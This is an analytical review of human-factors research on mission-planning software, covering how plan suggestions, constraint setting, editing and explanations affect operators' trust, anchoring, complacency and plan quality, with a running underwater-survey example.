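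One likely reason is that the plan with the most points isn't always the best use of the time. For example, if one kind of plan earns 100 points in ten minutes and another earns 60 in four, repeating the first for 20 minutes earns 200 points, while repeating the second earns 300. The display of the four highest-scoring plans also selected plans by points but led to better results, so seeing a few runners-up evidently helped. A single recommendation that took the whole mission into account might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

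### Several alternatives

A planner that offers several plans can begin by discarding any that are worse than another in every way. Suppose it finds five survey plans: A (95% coverage, 6% chance of loss), B (85%, 2%), C (70%, 1%), D (75%, 1.5%) and E (80%, 3%). It can discard E because B has higher coverage and a lower chance of loss. The other four remain because each has either higher coverage or lower risk than any other plan. These remaining plans are called Pareto-optimal, and together they show the trade-offs open to the operator.

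The planner can find them by solving the same problem repeatedly with different limits. It finds plans C, D, B and A when risk is capped at 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 6%, respectively. Weighting the objectives instead would have missed D.

Another method is evolutionary search, in which the planner scores a batch of candidate plans on every aim and keeps those that no other candidate beats. It then alters and combines these to make the next batch. *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning* (Fouse, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) describes LADON, which uses this method to plan how drones are launched from commercial ships and recovered on others. The user sets the limits, compares the resulting plans, and either picks one or changes the limits and tries again. The search may miss better plans, and the user cannot tell from the list whether it has.

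The list may be short enough to read if there are only two aims. But with five or six, almost every plan is better than the others at something, so a great many stay on the list and somebody has to decide which ones to display. Applying rules like those in Behymer and colleagues' experiment to the four survey plans shows how much that decision matters.

| Rule for the display | Plans the operator sees |
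|---|---|
| Most coverage | A |
| The two with the most coverage | A, B |
| The best on each measure | A, C |
| All Pareto-optimal plans | A, B, C, D |

The rule that picks the best plan on each measure leaves out B, the compromise many people would want, even though it sounds like the fairest rule. An operator who sees only A and C could reasonably conclude that she has to choose between a risky full map and a safe partial one. She may study both plans carefully and feel confident in her choice without knowing that the display omitted the plan she would have preferred.

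Another danger is that the software will suggest plans that are nearly identical. The four plans with the most coverage could all be versions of A with slightly different turns. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, argue that people who reject a plan usually dislike something about it, and a similar plan will probably have the same fault. They therefore designed a display for a three-drone mission that shows the best available plan for each drone to do the job, but they didn't have time to test it.

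### Comparing plans on one screen

Fouse and colleagues tested two displays for LADON's plans with 22 people. The "list view" showed each plan in detail, with a map, while the "model view" put the main figures for all the plans in one table. Half the participants started with each display and then switched. On a ten-point scale, they found the task easier with the list view (8.3 against 7.5, p = 0.031) but were more confident that they had assessed the plans accurately with the model view (8.1 against 6.8, p = 0.076).

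Neither result is strong. Participants rated 13 statements, so one difference at the 0.03 level could easily be chance, and they tended to prefer whichever display they used second. The study also doesn't report whether they chose good plans, so it can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. The comments are more useful. Participants wanted to pick out the best two or three plans quickly and then compare those in depth, which neither display supported well by itself.

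Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, describe a cockpit display from the German Aerospace Center that is meant to support both steps. They worked with fighter pilots to arrange the facts about a plan in five levels. The top level shows the expected success rate. The second shows compliance with the mission's objectives and the level of risk, and the third shows details such as timing, resource use and danger to each group of aircraft. Grey icons mark no problem, yellow a moderate one and red a serious one. Pilots see these three levels for every plan side by side, and click for the rest, such as the state of an engine. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the display with pilots.

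The success rate at the top of the display deserves some suspicion. Ernst and colleagues describe it as the sum of the two measures below it, but in their example a plan with 60% compliance and 80% risk has a success rate of 40%, which fits a plain average of 60% compliance and 20% safety. Applied to the survey mission, with coverage as compliance, that average gives A 94.5%, B 91.5% and C 84.5%. The planner would produce the same ranking with an objective weight of 1 on risk, at which losing the vehicle counts as no worse than failing to map one area. An operator who asked for alternatives so that she could weigh the risk herself would find that the largest figure on the screen already includes a weighting of it.

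### One proposal or several in a helicopter simulator

Roth and Schulte compared giving pilots one proposal, several alternatives, or no suggestions. They tested ten military helicopter pilots, who averaged almost 2,500 flight hours. In a simulator, each pilot commanded three drones on six short transport missions while units on the ground asked to borrow the drones. The pilot had to fit every request into the mission plan.

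Without suggestions, pilots fitted the request into the schedule by hand. When the planner offered alternatives, it generated workable ways to fit the request in and showed the delays each would cause, but didn't rank them. When it offered a proposal, it showed only the option it rated highest, though pilots could require a particular drone or a different place in the schedule and get a new proposal. Once in each mission, the researchers froze the simulation without warning and asked the pilot to mark the drones' positions on an empty map. Around each mark, the pilot drew the area in which the drone might be.

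| Average result (lower is better) | No suggestions | Several alternatives | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 25.2 | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Workload (0–6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in drone positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Area of uncertainty | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

Pilots responded fastest and reported the least effort when the software offered only one proposal, but they also had the poorest idea of where their drones were. Roth and Schulte suspect that working through a decision helps people remember it, so they remember less of a ready-made solution.

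They also state that the results are not statistically significant, although they later call some of the differences significant. The experiment had only ten pilots, so the pattern is a reason to run a larger one. It also measured performance only by speed, and nobody scored how well the pilots fitted the requests in. Some of the time saved may have come from the buttons, which were further apart when pilots worked by hand.

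For an operator who approves a plan in advance, knowing what is in the plan matters far more than saving eight seconds. The pilots who accepted proposals seem to have known less about their plans. They were at least partly aware of this, since they drew larger areas of uncertainty and some mentioned it. If operators at a planning desk are equally aware, a simple safeguard would be to ask them to sketch the route from memory before they approve it.

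### Repairs to the operator's own draft

The operator can also write the plan herself and have the software check and complete it. RADAR, Arizona State University's system for fire chiefs, uses standard planning methods to do this (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose the survey operator drafts three actions: survey the north, survey the south, return. The software validates the draft by checking each action in order to see whether everything it requires will be true at that point. If surveying the south needs 50% of the battery and only 30% will be left after surveying the north, the software reports the unmet battery requirement as the fault.

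To repair the draft, the planner searches for the optimal valid plan among those that contain the operator's actions in the order she gave them. It presents anything it has to add, such as a recharge between the two surveys, as a suggested fix that she can undo. Because a repair preserves her actions, it can turn a poor draft into a valid but still poor plan. For example, a different route might have let the vehicle survey both areas on one charge.

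RADAR can also calculate what one of the operator's choices costs:

$$\Delta = C(\hat{\pi}) - C(\pi)$$

Here $C(\hat{\pi})$ is the lowest cost of any plan that includes her action, and $C(\pi)$ is the lowest cost without that requirement. If a detour to photograph a wreck makes the shortest possible mission nine hours instead of seven, $\Delta$ is two hours. She may know that the wreck is worth the extra time, but the planner has no information about its value.

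Fire chiefs were hard to recruit, so Grover and colleagues tested these functions on university students planning their courses. Each of 56 participants drew up two study plans that had to satisfy the university's rules, with 20 minutes for each. One group had only a button that showed whether the plan was valid. A second could also see the specific errors in the plan (validation), a third could ask the planner to complete the plan (suggestion), and the fourth had both functions.

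The group with both functions finished significantly faster than the group with the bare check (p < 0.05 for the first plan and p < 0.01 for the second). Neither function alone made a significant difference, but with 13 to 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. About half the participants who could ask for suggestions said they were happy with their final plan, more than in the other groups.

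Participants asked for suggestions about four times each, then deleted and replaced many of the suggested courses because the planner accounted for the rules but not for what they wanted to study. They hardly ever opened the explanations of the suggestions. In their comments, they tended to prefer validation, which showed them exactly what was wrong when they were stuck.

This is encouraging for mission planning, but students know their own tastes in courses well. An operator may not have as strong a preference between two ways of crossing a current, and might keep a suggestion that a student would have deleted. The experiment measured time and satisfaction, but not the quality of the valid plans.

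Operators can also make the repairs themselves while the software recalculates measures such as distance or travel time. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy had 34 people, mostly graduate students, plan walking routes for astronauts on the Moon. Participants moved waypoints on a map to minimize distance, travel time, the astronaut's energy use, or energy use combined with the angle of the sun, depending on the trial. The software displayed the new total after each change. Participants had about four minutes before a time penalty applied.

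When the cost figures were accurate, editing rarely made routes worse. Only 2% of submitted routes were worse than the participant's first attempt. The researchers then made the software's cost model inaccurate and told participants they had. With the inaccurate model, 6 of the 34 participants submitted a route that was worse than their first on travel time, by 17% on average, and 12 submitted one that was worse on energy and sunlight combined, by 3% on average.

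These participants worked hard on their plans, but the feedback they received was misleading. How much the figures moved may also have mattered. In one example, a small change to a route moved the travel-time figure by 26%, while a larger change moved the combined figure by only 2.6%. Cummings and colleagues think the big swings tempted people to keep adjusting.

They conclude that performance generally fell when the model was inaccurate, but the drop is clearer for energy and sunlight than for travel time. On energy and sunlight, routes were 6.5% worse than the best possible route with the accurate model and 10.5% worse with the inaccurate one. On travel time, the gap went from 26% to 22%, which is not a significant change. Everyone did the inaccurate trials last, on rotated versions of maps they had already seen, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

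### Warnings that leave the choice open

A planner can help even before the operator has drafted anything, by working backwards from the goal to find landmarks, which are states that every successful plan must reach. Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, explain how an early version of RADAR used them. Any plan to put out a small fire has to get either large or small fire engines to it, so as soon as the fire chief chooses that goal, RADAR displays a message that engines are needed. If none are available, it can warn that the goal cannot be achieved until the chief requests more.

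Warnings interfere less than a recommended plan because the operator sees a short message and remains free to plan as she likes. But she may not realize that the absence of a warning means only that the plan passed the model's checks. Fishing nets that aren't in the model, for example, won't trigger a warning.

Designers also have to decide whether a warning should block the plan. Vadlamudi and colleagues asked seven people who had seen the system. Four wanted an alert to stop a plan from going out, and three wanted a warning they could override. All seven said the alerts made them more aware of the situation, but nobody tested this.

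Vadlamudi and colleagues suggest that the software could learn which alerts people can safely override, and then warn about those instead of blocking the plan. This seems unwise for a vehicle that nobody can reach, because the software could relax a limit after a few lucky missions. Safe returns are as weak a guide to the risk here as they were for Autosub3. It would be better to block the plan and let the operator correct the model where it is wrong, with a record of who made each correction and why.

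### Anchoring and complacency

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. An operator who corrects a suggested route may fix its worst leg but keep an overall shape that she would never have drawn herself. Complacency is checking less because one expects the software to be right. Either can lead an operator to approve a bad plan, but anchoring can do so even when she has checked the plan thoroughly.

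*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) reports an online experiment with 247 people in which the researchers expected to find anchoring. Participants assigned delivery trucks to regions of a map to maximize revenue. On each of four maps, they received a plan from a different simulated "bot", corrected it, and rated their trust in the bot. The bots' plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible revenue. The researchers designed the flawed plans to look plausible but contain faults that a careful novice could find.

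Participants trusted the perfect bot significantly more than the 40% bot. Their final plans were also significantly better when they started from the perfect plan than from any other. Frame and colleagues suggest that people recognised bad advice and distrusted it, but remained anchored to it.

The results fit that account, but there is a simpler explanation: someone who starts with a perfect plan has nothing to fix. To separate the two, the experiment needed a group that planned the same routes without advice. If that group reached 80% of the best revenue, and people correcting a 60% plan reached only 70%, the suggestion would have worsened their results. If the group without advice reached only 60%, the same flawed suggestion would have helped. Frame and colleagues had no such group, so their study suggests anchoring but doesn't establish it.

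Some of the researchers' figures even suggest that participants did not simply copy the bots. If they had, the bots' accuracy would have accounted for nearly all the variation in participants' accuracy. It accounted for 3–4% on the first two maps and for too little to detect on the last two. Participants must therefore have changed the plans a good deal, and the link is so weak that many of them very likely spoiled the perfect plan. Average scores on the four maps ranged from 72.5% to 76.9%. If the researchers scored people and bots on the same scale, someone who accepted all four plans unread would have averaged 70%, so participants' changes gained them only a few points.

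The claim that participants calibrated their trust also needs qualifying, because the bots' accuracy explained only 1.5% to 6.5% of the variation in trust, depending on the map. On average, participants trusted better bots more, but how much a participant trusted a bot was a poor guide to how good it was. Those who said they were familiar with route planning trusted the bots more and did worse. That is worrying if it holds for professionals, though online participants may overstate what they know.

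The evidence for complacency is weaker. In Frame and colleagues' experiment, trust declined from map to map, which was appropriate because most of the advice was bad. Complacency is a greater danger with a planner that is nearly always right, which this experiment did not test. Cummings and colleagues told their participants that the cost model was wrong, which would make most people wary. Roth and Schulte's pilots remembered less after accepting proposals, but none of the proposals contained a planted error, so it is impossible to tell whether the pilots would have missed one.

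According to Cummings and colleagues, however, earlier aviation research generally found that people became complacent and relied too much on the automation when they had no part in creating the route. One study they cite, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), examined planning aids that fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Thirty airline pilots thought aloud as they used such an aid, and the study found that its design strongly influenced how they explored the options and what they decided.

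A direct test in mission planning would give operators many sound plans in a row and then, without warning, one with a serious but visible flaw. The researchers would record which pages each operator opened, for how long, and whether she approved the plan. An operator who never opened the page with the flaw was complacent. Anchoring would be the better explanation if she found the flaw but made too small a correction.

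### Advice that fits the operator's values

Operators may reject a sound suggestion because the planner weighs risk differently than they do. The planner could avoid this by learning an operator's priorities from her past choices and adopting them. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 12 engineering students, and *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reported the same experiment with 24 students. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote the first paper, so the 24 students may include the original 12, and the two reports may not be independent.

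Each participant guided a simulated soldier through 40 sites that might contain a threat. At each site, a software agent recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going in without it, which was faster but could injure the soldier. The participant also saw a drone's estimate of the threat on the screen and chose between the two options.

The agent scored each option as

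$$R = -w_h h - (1 - w_h)\,c$$

where $h$ is the harm to the soldier, $c$ is the time lost, and $w_h$ is the weight on health. In the researchers' simulation of the task, an injury and a delay each cost 10 points before weighting. With $w_h = 0.5$, using the armoured robot costs 5 points and going without it costs 5 points times the chance of a threat, so the agent never recommends the robot unless a threat is certain. Someone with $w_h = 0.8$ would pay 2 points for the robot, or 8 times the chance of a threat without it, and so wants it whenever that chance is above 25%.

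The agent estimated $w_h$ from the participant's choices. It kept a probability for each possible weight and, after every choice, raised the probability of the weights that made that choice likely. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, and the participant sends in the robot at a site where someone with a weight of 0.8 would do so 90% of the time and someone with a weight of 0.5 only 30%. The probability of 0.8 then rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

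The 24 students each completed one mission with each of three agents. One agent assumed that the student shared its values, another learned the student's values but still based its recommendations on its own, and the third adopted the student's values.

| Average result | Assumed shared values | Learned, kept its own | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices matching the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
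| Workload (0–100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance (0–100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Participants trusted and agreed with the agent that adopted their values significantly more. They also thought they performed better with it, but their measured performance did not differ significantly. The performance score combined the health and time left at the end, weighted by how much each participant said they cared about each. Scores varied a lot between participants, so the agent could still have improved performance modestly.

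Bhat and colleagues give a plausible reason for this. The display usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, and they acted in much the same way whichever agent was advising them. The adaptive agent predicted what they would do and recommended it, so participants agreed with it more often, but it changed few of their decisions. The other agents were also a weak comparison, because their fixed values came from an uninformed guess, while most people probably care more about a soldier's health than about saving a few seconds. Bhat and colleagues therefore claim a benefit only where the agent has no good prior estimate of the person's values.

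Some of the extra trust was deserved. A participant who wanted to protect the soldier had good reason to prefer an agent with the same goal. But that agent was no better at judging whether a site contained a threat. In the survey mission, a planner that had learned the operator's priorities might recommend A because she usually accepts more risk for a fuller map. That would give her good reason to believe that A suits her, but not that its chance of loss is 6%.

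Advice fitted to the operator can also remove a useful disagreement. If she habitually takes too much risk under ice, a planner that learns from her choices will recommend too much risk as well, and she will probably take its agreement as confirmation. With a planner based on different values, she would at least have had to justify her choice. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task. On Autosub3's missions, the director was responsible for setting the acceptable risk, so a planner that adapted to the operator would have learned from the wrong person.

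## How taking part in planning affects trust and the plan

An operator who sets the planner's limits or repairs its suggestions helps make the plan she later approves. Some designers involve operators in this way to build trust. *User Interaction with an Automated Solver* describes MEXAR, a tool that plans when the European Space Agency's Mars Express spacecraft sends the data stored in its onboard memory to Earth. Its interactive display is meant to help users trust the automated algorithm and to involve them deeply in solving the problem.

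Involving operators in planning is safe only if they still distrust bad plans. If taking part raises their trust in every plan, they will approve more bad plans as well as more good ones.

### Fit, understanding and ownership

An operator may trust a plan she worked on because it fits her aims, for example if she asked for more coverage and got it. She may also trust it because she understands it better after seeing what happened each time she moved a waypoint, or because she feels that it is hers.

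Each of these would raise her trust in a sound plan, so researchers can tell them apart only by using flawed plans. Suppose the survey vehicle's return leg runs against a current that will drain the battery. The operator can see the current on her screen, and a colleague who took no part in the planning reviews the same plan.

| Why she trusts the plan more | Her trust in the flawed plan | Her colleague's trust in it |
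|---|---|---|
| It fits her aims | Stays high | Equally high, if he shares her aims |
| She understands it better | Falls, because she notices the current | Stays high, because he is less likely to notice |
| She feels it is hers | Stays high | Lower than hers |

Only the operator's better understanding of the plan protects the vehicle from the current. A plan that matches her preferences more closely would help with a different kind of flaw, such as taking more risk than she wants, because she would have changed that while planning. Feeling that the plan is hers helps with neither problem, and could make her slower to accept a colleague's warning.

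People can also feel they understand a plan when they don't. Their trust would then stay high, as it would with ownership, so researchers have to test what people know about the plan as well as ask whether they understand it.

### Guiding a search behaviour as it evolves

In *Dancing With Algorithms*, Gutzwiller and Reeder (2021) had participants judge behaviours and help select which ones to keep as an evolutionary algorithm learned how an unmanned vehicle should search an area. Participants had little interaction with the algorithm in one condition and a lot in another. The researchers measured how much participants trusted and preferred the resulting behaviours, and whether they could recognise them.

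Participants trusted and preferred the behaviours that people had helped to shape over those the software had learned on its own, and they could tell the two kinds apart. The human-guided behaviours performed nearly as well as the machine-learned ones, so the extra trust was not due to better searching.

That trust could still be useful. If operators refuse a good search behaviour because they had no say in it, a slightly different one they will use may be more useful. But a finding that people trust human-guided behaviours more does not show that they would reject a bad one. Gutzwiller and Reeder call the method promising and say it needs more work.

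An earlier experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder (2017), reported in *Human interactive machine learning for trust in teams of autonomous robots*, had a different result for trust. Yurkovich (2020) describes the method in *This Is My Robot*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Participants guided the evolution of a search plan. They then compared human-guided plans with plans evolved without people, chose the one they thought would cover the area better, and rated their trust from 1 to 100. They chose the human-guided plans more often but trusted them less.

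As Yurkovich points out, those participants were rating plans that someone else had guided. Ownership could not raise their trust, and the other person's habits may have lowered it. People preferred human-guided behaviours in both experiments, but the results for trust differed.

### Marines who thought they had taught a robot

Yurkovich came close to testing the effect of ownership alone. He had 40 infantry Marines practise with a small ground robot in a video game, in lessons on moving along hallways, searching rooms and approaching unusual objects. He told one group they were learning what the robot could do. He led the other group to believe they were teaching it, and showed them a diagram of a neural network that changed after each exercise.

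A hidden person controlled the real robot's "autonomous" behaviour in the live trial, so teaching the robot in the game couldn't make it fit a Marine's aims any better. During the trial, the Marines counted coloured blocks on another screen while eye-tracking glasses recorded how often they looked at the robot's camera view. They also chose between autonomous and remote control, and filled in a questionnaire about trust.

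The Marines who believed they were teaching spent significantly longer in the game, but the groups did not differ significantly in any indicator of trust or in how well they did the counting task. Yurkovich saw only a possible trend towards preferring a robot that users had trained.

He had calculated that he needed 50 participants to detect a fairly large effect, but a snowstorm kept ten away. The result is therefore some evidence against a very large effect of ownership, but little evidence about a moderate one. Spending an hour or so on a game is also a poor substitute for working on a plan for weeks and defending it in meetings.

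### Editing a language model's plans

Editing has a more direct effect on a plan, and He and colleagues tested it with six plans, three sound and three with known faults. The plans came from an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the assistant carried out a plan, and the others had to take it as it was. In each group, some participants could correct the assistant's actions during execution, while the rest had to accept the result.

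| | No editing, no correction | No editing, correction | Editing, no correction | Editing and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Plan quality (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Plans judged correctly | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct outcomes | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People who could edit the plan but not correct actions were in much the same position as an operator who approves a mission in advance. They had the fewest correct outcomes, although the overall differences in outcomes were not statistically significant. People who could also correct actions had a chance to catch mistakes, including any they had introduced.

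Editing significantly lowered the average quality of the plans. Some of the drop was almost inevitable, because the three sound plans already had the top mark and edits could not raise it. But participants also made a flawed plan for booking a television repair worse, and the only plan they improved was one for a currency exchange.

That plan is also the clearest example of one that looked right but was wrong. The task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant turned each step into a single action, as the tutorial had explained, so it missed one of them. The assistant failed every time when participants could not edit the plan, yet 89% of those who could neither edit nor correct said they trusted it. When participants could edit the plan, the assistant succeeded only 10–13% of the time, because most of them did not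 repair it.

Participants who could not edit all saw the same plans. Averaged across the tasks, 87% of them trusted the flawed plans and the same share trusted the sound ones. Trusting every plan would have been correct half the time, and none of the four groups did noticeably better. He and colleagues think the plans looked trustworthy because they were clearly structured and covered most of what each task required. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

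A plan's mark did not always predict its result. The plan for paying off a credit card lost marks but led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The plan for a trip to Japan earned the top mark, but without human correction it led to the right result only 3–6% of the time, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. An operator can therefore judge a plan correctly and still see the mission fail because the software carries it out badly.

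People who edited the plans were significantly less confident in them, whereas a strong ownership effect should have made them more confident. Their overall trust in the assistant did not change significantly, and they reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Their lower confidence did not help them find the flawed plans.

Ownership could have affected trust in one task, which involved setting alarms. The assistant's plan was sound, but people who could edit it ended up with worse plans and significantly fewer correct outcomes. They were also significantly worse at judging whether the plan was sound. They may have trusted plans they had damaged or doubted plans that were still good, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

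Trained operators would probably do less damage to a plan than these participants, who had just learned an unfamiliar format and stood to earn a bonus of five pence for a good plan. A mission planner may also make fewer mistakes than this assistant did, but that would not make the remaining ones easier to find.

### Seeing what each change does

Editing helped people judge plans in another experiment, where the software showed them the effect of every change. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, used a tool that plans routes for electricians, who have to reach each customer within a certain period. The best plan has the shortest total distance. Participants rated solvers, the programs that search for such a plan. A good solver gave near-optimal plans, a medium one gave plans 15% worse, and a poor one 30% worse.

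Some participants could only inspect the plan. Others could drag a customer to a different time or electrician and see the new total distance. One version also had a button that put a single electrician's visits into the best order. When participants could change the plans, their trust matched the quality of the solvers significantly better.

Trying changes to a plan may help an operator judge how good it is. If a planner proposes routes totalling 130 km and the operator cuts that to 118 km by moving two customers, she learns that the planner missed something simple. If she tries ten changes and every one makes the routes longer, she has some reason to think the plan is good, though a completely different plan may still be better.

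Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues had no such figure to watch. They could rewrite a step, but they only saw what the assistant would do with it during execution, when it was too late to change the plan. This may explain why editing improved judgment in one experiment and not in the other, though the experiments also used different tasks and measures of trust. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step during editing, which would give participants some of the same feedback.

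Such feedback helps only if the figure is right, and people planning Moon walks with a faulty cost model were given wrong figures. An operator could try dozens of return routes for the survey vehicle and find none that appeared to use less battery than the planned one, even though the planner's model ignored the water current in every estimate.

Liu and colleagues also tested a weaker kind of involvement, in which people watched a solver work but could not change anything. Twenty-eight participants saw some plans with an animation of the longer routes the solver had found earlier and a chart of how the route length fell. They said this display helped them understand both solvers better. But it raised their trust only in the poor solver, and by more than was warranted. One participant took the falling line as a sign that the solver was working properly.

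The line also fell for the poor solver. The researchers had scaled the charts so that all the lines had a similar slope, because people in a trial run had judged the solvers by how steep the line was. Participants therefore felt they understood more after seeing charts that gave them very little information about quality.

### Stating a strategy for the planner to follow

With a constraint-setting interface, people take part mainly by saying what they want. Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, tested such a planner on Risk, a board game about conquering territory. A player describes a strategy in ordinary language. A language model turns it into pairs, each made up of an intention, such as deterring an enemy at a border, and a constraint a computer can check, such as placing five troops on a certain territory. The planner searches for moves that satisfy the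 constraints. A final check deletes any remaining violations without replacing them, which can leave gaps in the plan. The player then accepts the plan or asks for changes.

Eighteen people with an average age of about 22 tried three versions. One version followed the player's strategy, another ignored it and tried only to win, and a third deliberately acted against it. Players rated the version that followed their strategy significantly higher for trust than the version that ignored it (p = 0.0001) and the version that opposed it (p = 0.0014). They also rated it higher for usability, transparency and alignment with their strategy.

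The differences are large, but the comparison is weak because almost anyone would trust a planner that does what they ask more than one that ignores or opposes them. Alrashedy and colleagues say the design isolates the effect of pairing intentions with constraints, but it doesn't, because players did not also try a planner that followed their strategy without using the pairs.

They compared the planner with simpler ones by computer, using 1,053 written strategies and the troop placements that went with them. They measured how far each planner's placement was from the person's, so lower scores mean a closer match. With the language model GPT-4.1, their method scored 0.51. The same model scored 0.54 when it reasoned step by step without the pairs, and 0.60 when it answered directly. In a smaller test, keeping the intentions but removing the constraints raised the score only from 0.51 to 0.52.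 Players might hardly notice the difference between this planner and a simpler one that also tried to follow their strategy.

The ratings are more informative about fit. Players did not trust the version that was trying to win any more than the one working against their strategy. People who already have a plan can apparently distrust a planner that pursues the same final goal by another route as much as one that opposes them. We can't tell from the ratings whether the plans that players trusted were better. In the soldier simulation, a better fit raised trust but did not measurably improve performance.

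Stating a strategy also adds a source of error, because the model may misinterpret it. People had not chosen about 18% of the territories the model inferred, and it missed about 19% of the territories they had chosen. One player wrote about starting on the yellow continent, which gave access to everywhere else, and spread 14 troops over five territories, but the software put all 14 on one territory.

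A player who looked at that plan would probably notice the misreading, but others are harder to see. If an operator asks for a plan that stays well clear of a shipping lane and the model turns this into 500 metres, the plan will satisfy the constraint even if she meant two kilometres. To catch the mistake, she has to read the constraint itself.

### Suggestions compared with constraint setting

None of these experiments compared suggestions with constraint setting for planning the same missions. The MIT experiment with surveillance drones comes closest, but everyone in it received suggested schedules, so it can't show the effect of replacing one kind of tool with the other.

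Results from separate experiments would be easier to compare if they shared a baseline, such as planning by hand. He et al. compared editing a plan with accepting it unchanged, while Alrashedy et al. compared a planner that followed instructions with planners that didn't. An effect may look larger in one experiment only because the alternative was worse. Indirect comparison can suggest where each tool is likely to help or fail, but it can't show which produces better plans or better-calibrated trust.

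| | Suggestions | Constraint setting |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Measured: editing plans increased mental demand and frustration | Measured: phase lines made no significant difference compared with waypoints |
| Plans considered | Inferred: the operator compares only the plans on display | Inferred: the planner searches widely, but the operator may see one plan |
| Errors caught | Measured: most people trusted flawed plans | Inferred: the planner blocks breaches of stated limits and misses everything else |
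| Responsibility felt | Inferred: for accepting the plan | Inferred: for the limits, and perhaps less for the rest |

The two workload measurements come from tasks too different to show which tool takes less work. It seems likely that reviewing suggestions takes longer as plans get longer, while drawing a keep-out area takes the same effort for ten waypoints as for a hundred. But operators may have to restate their limits several times, like the search-and-rescue specialist who went through 17 rounds.

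Constraint setting lets the planner evaluate far more plans, but the operator won't necessarily consider more herself. If she caps the survey vehicle's risk at 3%, she gets plan B and may never learn that plan D would halve the distance to plan C's risk. A list of suggestions would show her both plans if the software included them.

The tools should also catch different errors. A limit works even when the operator is tired, but she has to look at the route to discover a hazard she forgot to mention, such as the fishing nets. The experiment with the language-model assistant gives little reason to expect her to notice it, since most people missed a fault that the tutorial had prepared them for. Complacency would make her even less likely to notice.

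Responsibility is the hardest to compare because the trust questionnaires in these experiments measure how dependable operators find the software, not who they think should be held responsible for a loss. An operator who sets a 3% limit may feel more responsible than one who clicks "accept", because others can ask her to justify her choice. But she may also feel that her responsibility ended with setting the limits and doesn't extend to the route the planner chose.

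An experiment could settle much of this. Using the same planner and missions, researchers would have some operators set limits and others choose among suggestions. They would plant the same unmentioned hazard on the best route for both groups and count how many people in each approved the route. Having some operators review a plan that a colleague had worked on, instead of their own, would show how much of their trust came from ownership. After a simulated loss, the researchers could ask everyone to divide the responsibility between themselves, the planner and whoever had set the acceptable risk.

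## Explaining why the planner chose this plan

Suppose the planner recommends plan B for the survey mission, but the operator expected A, which maps more of the seabed. She wants a contrastive explanation, which explains why the planner chose this plan over a named alternative. A trade-off explanation lists what the alternative would gain and lose. For a what-if explanation, the planner makes a new plan that includes the operator's alternative, and the software compares it with the original. A goal-conflict explanation identifies the goals that no plan can meet together and those she could drop to make a plan possible.

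Any of these could make a plan easier to accept, but for approval it matters whether they also make a bad plan easier to reject.

### What people ask about a plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of plans in three settings and sorted the 168 questions the viewers asked. Of these, 157 were "why" questions. Seventy-five were about why the plan included a particular action, 35 about why it used one action instead of another, and 17 about why it left an action out. Most of the rest were about order and timing.

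Krarup and colleagues classify about 90% of the questions as contrastive, but the wording of a question can leave the alternative unclear. "Why does the vehicle surface at noon?" could mean why it surfaces at all or why it doesn't surface at two, and their classification treats these as separate questions. They give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "That's where the money is", which explains why he chose banks but not why he robbed. If planning software assumes the wrong alternative, its explanation can be correct and still not answer the operator's question.

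People's questions also change as they get to know a planner. On a project to automate drilling, users first asked general questions about the planner's model to check that it was right, then asked about particular actions once they trusted it. An operator who is new to a planner may therefore need answers that contrastive explanations don't give.

### Listing what an alternative would gain and lose

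The planner chose plan B, which has 10 points less coverage than plan A but a chance of loss 4 points lower. Compared with plan C, plan B has 15 points more coverage and a chance of loss 1 point higher. These comparisons show the operator that the planner will give up 2.5 points of coverage to lower the chance of loss by 1 point, but not 15. She can disagree with that tradeoff without seeing the objective weights.

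*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes software that explains why a robot chose its plan. For each of the robot's aims, the software looks for the best plan that improves on that aim by a set amount. It then fills in a template with the figures for the gain and the loss, and adds that the robot decided the gain was not worth the loss. If no plan does better on an aim, the software reports that instead.

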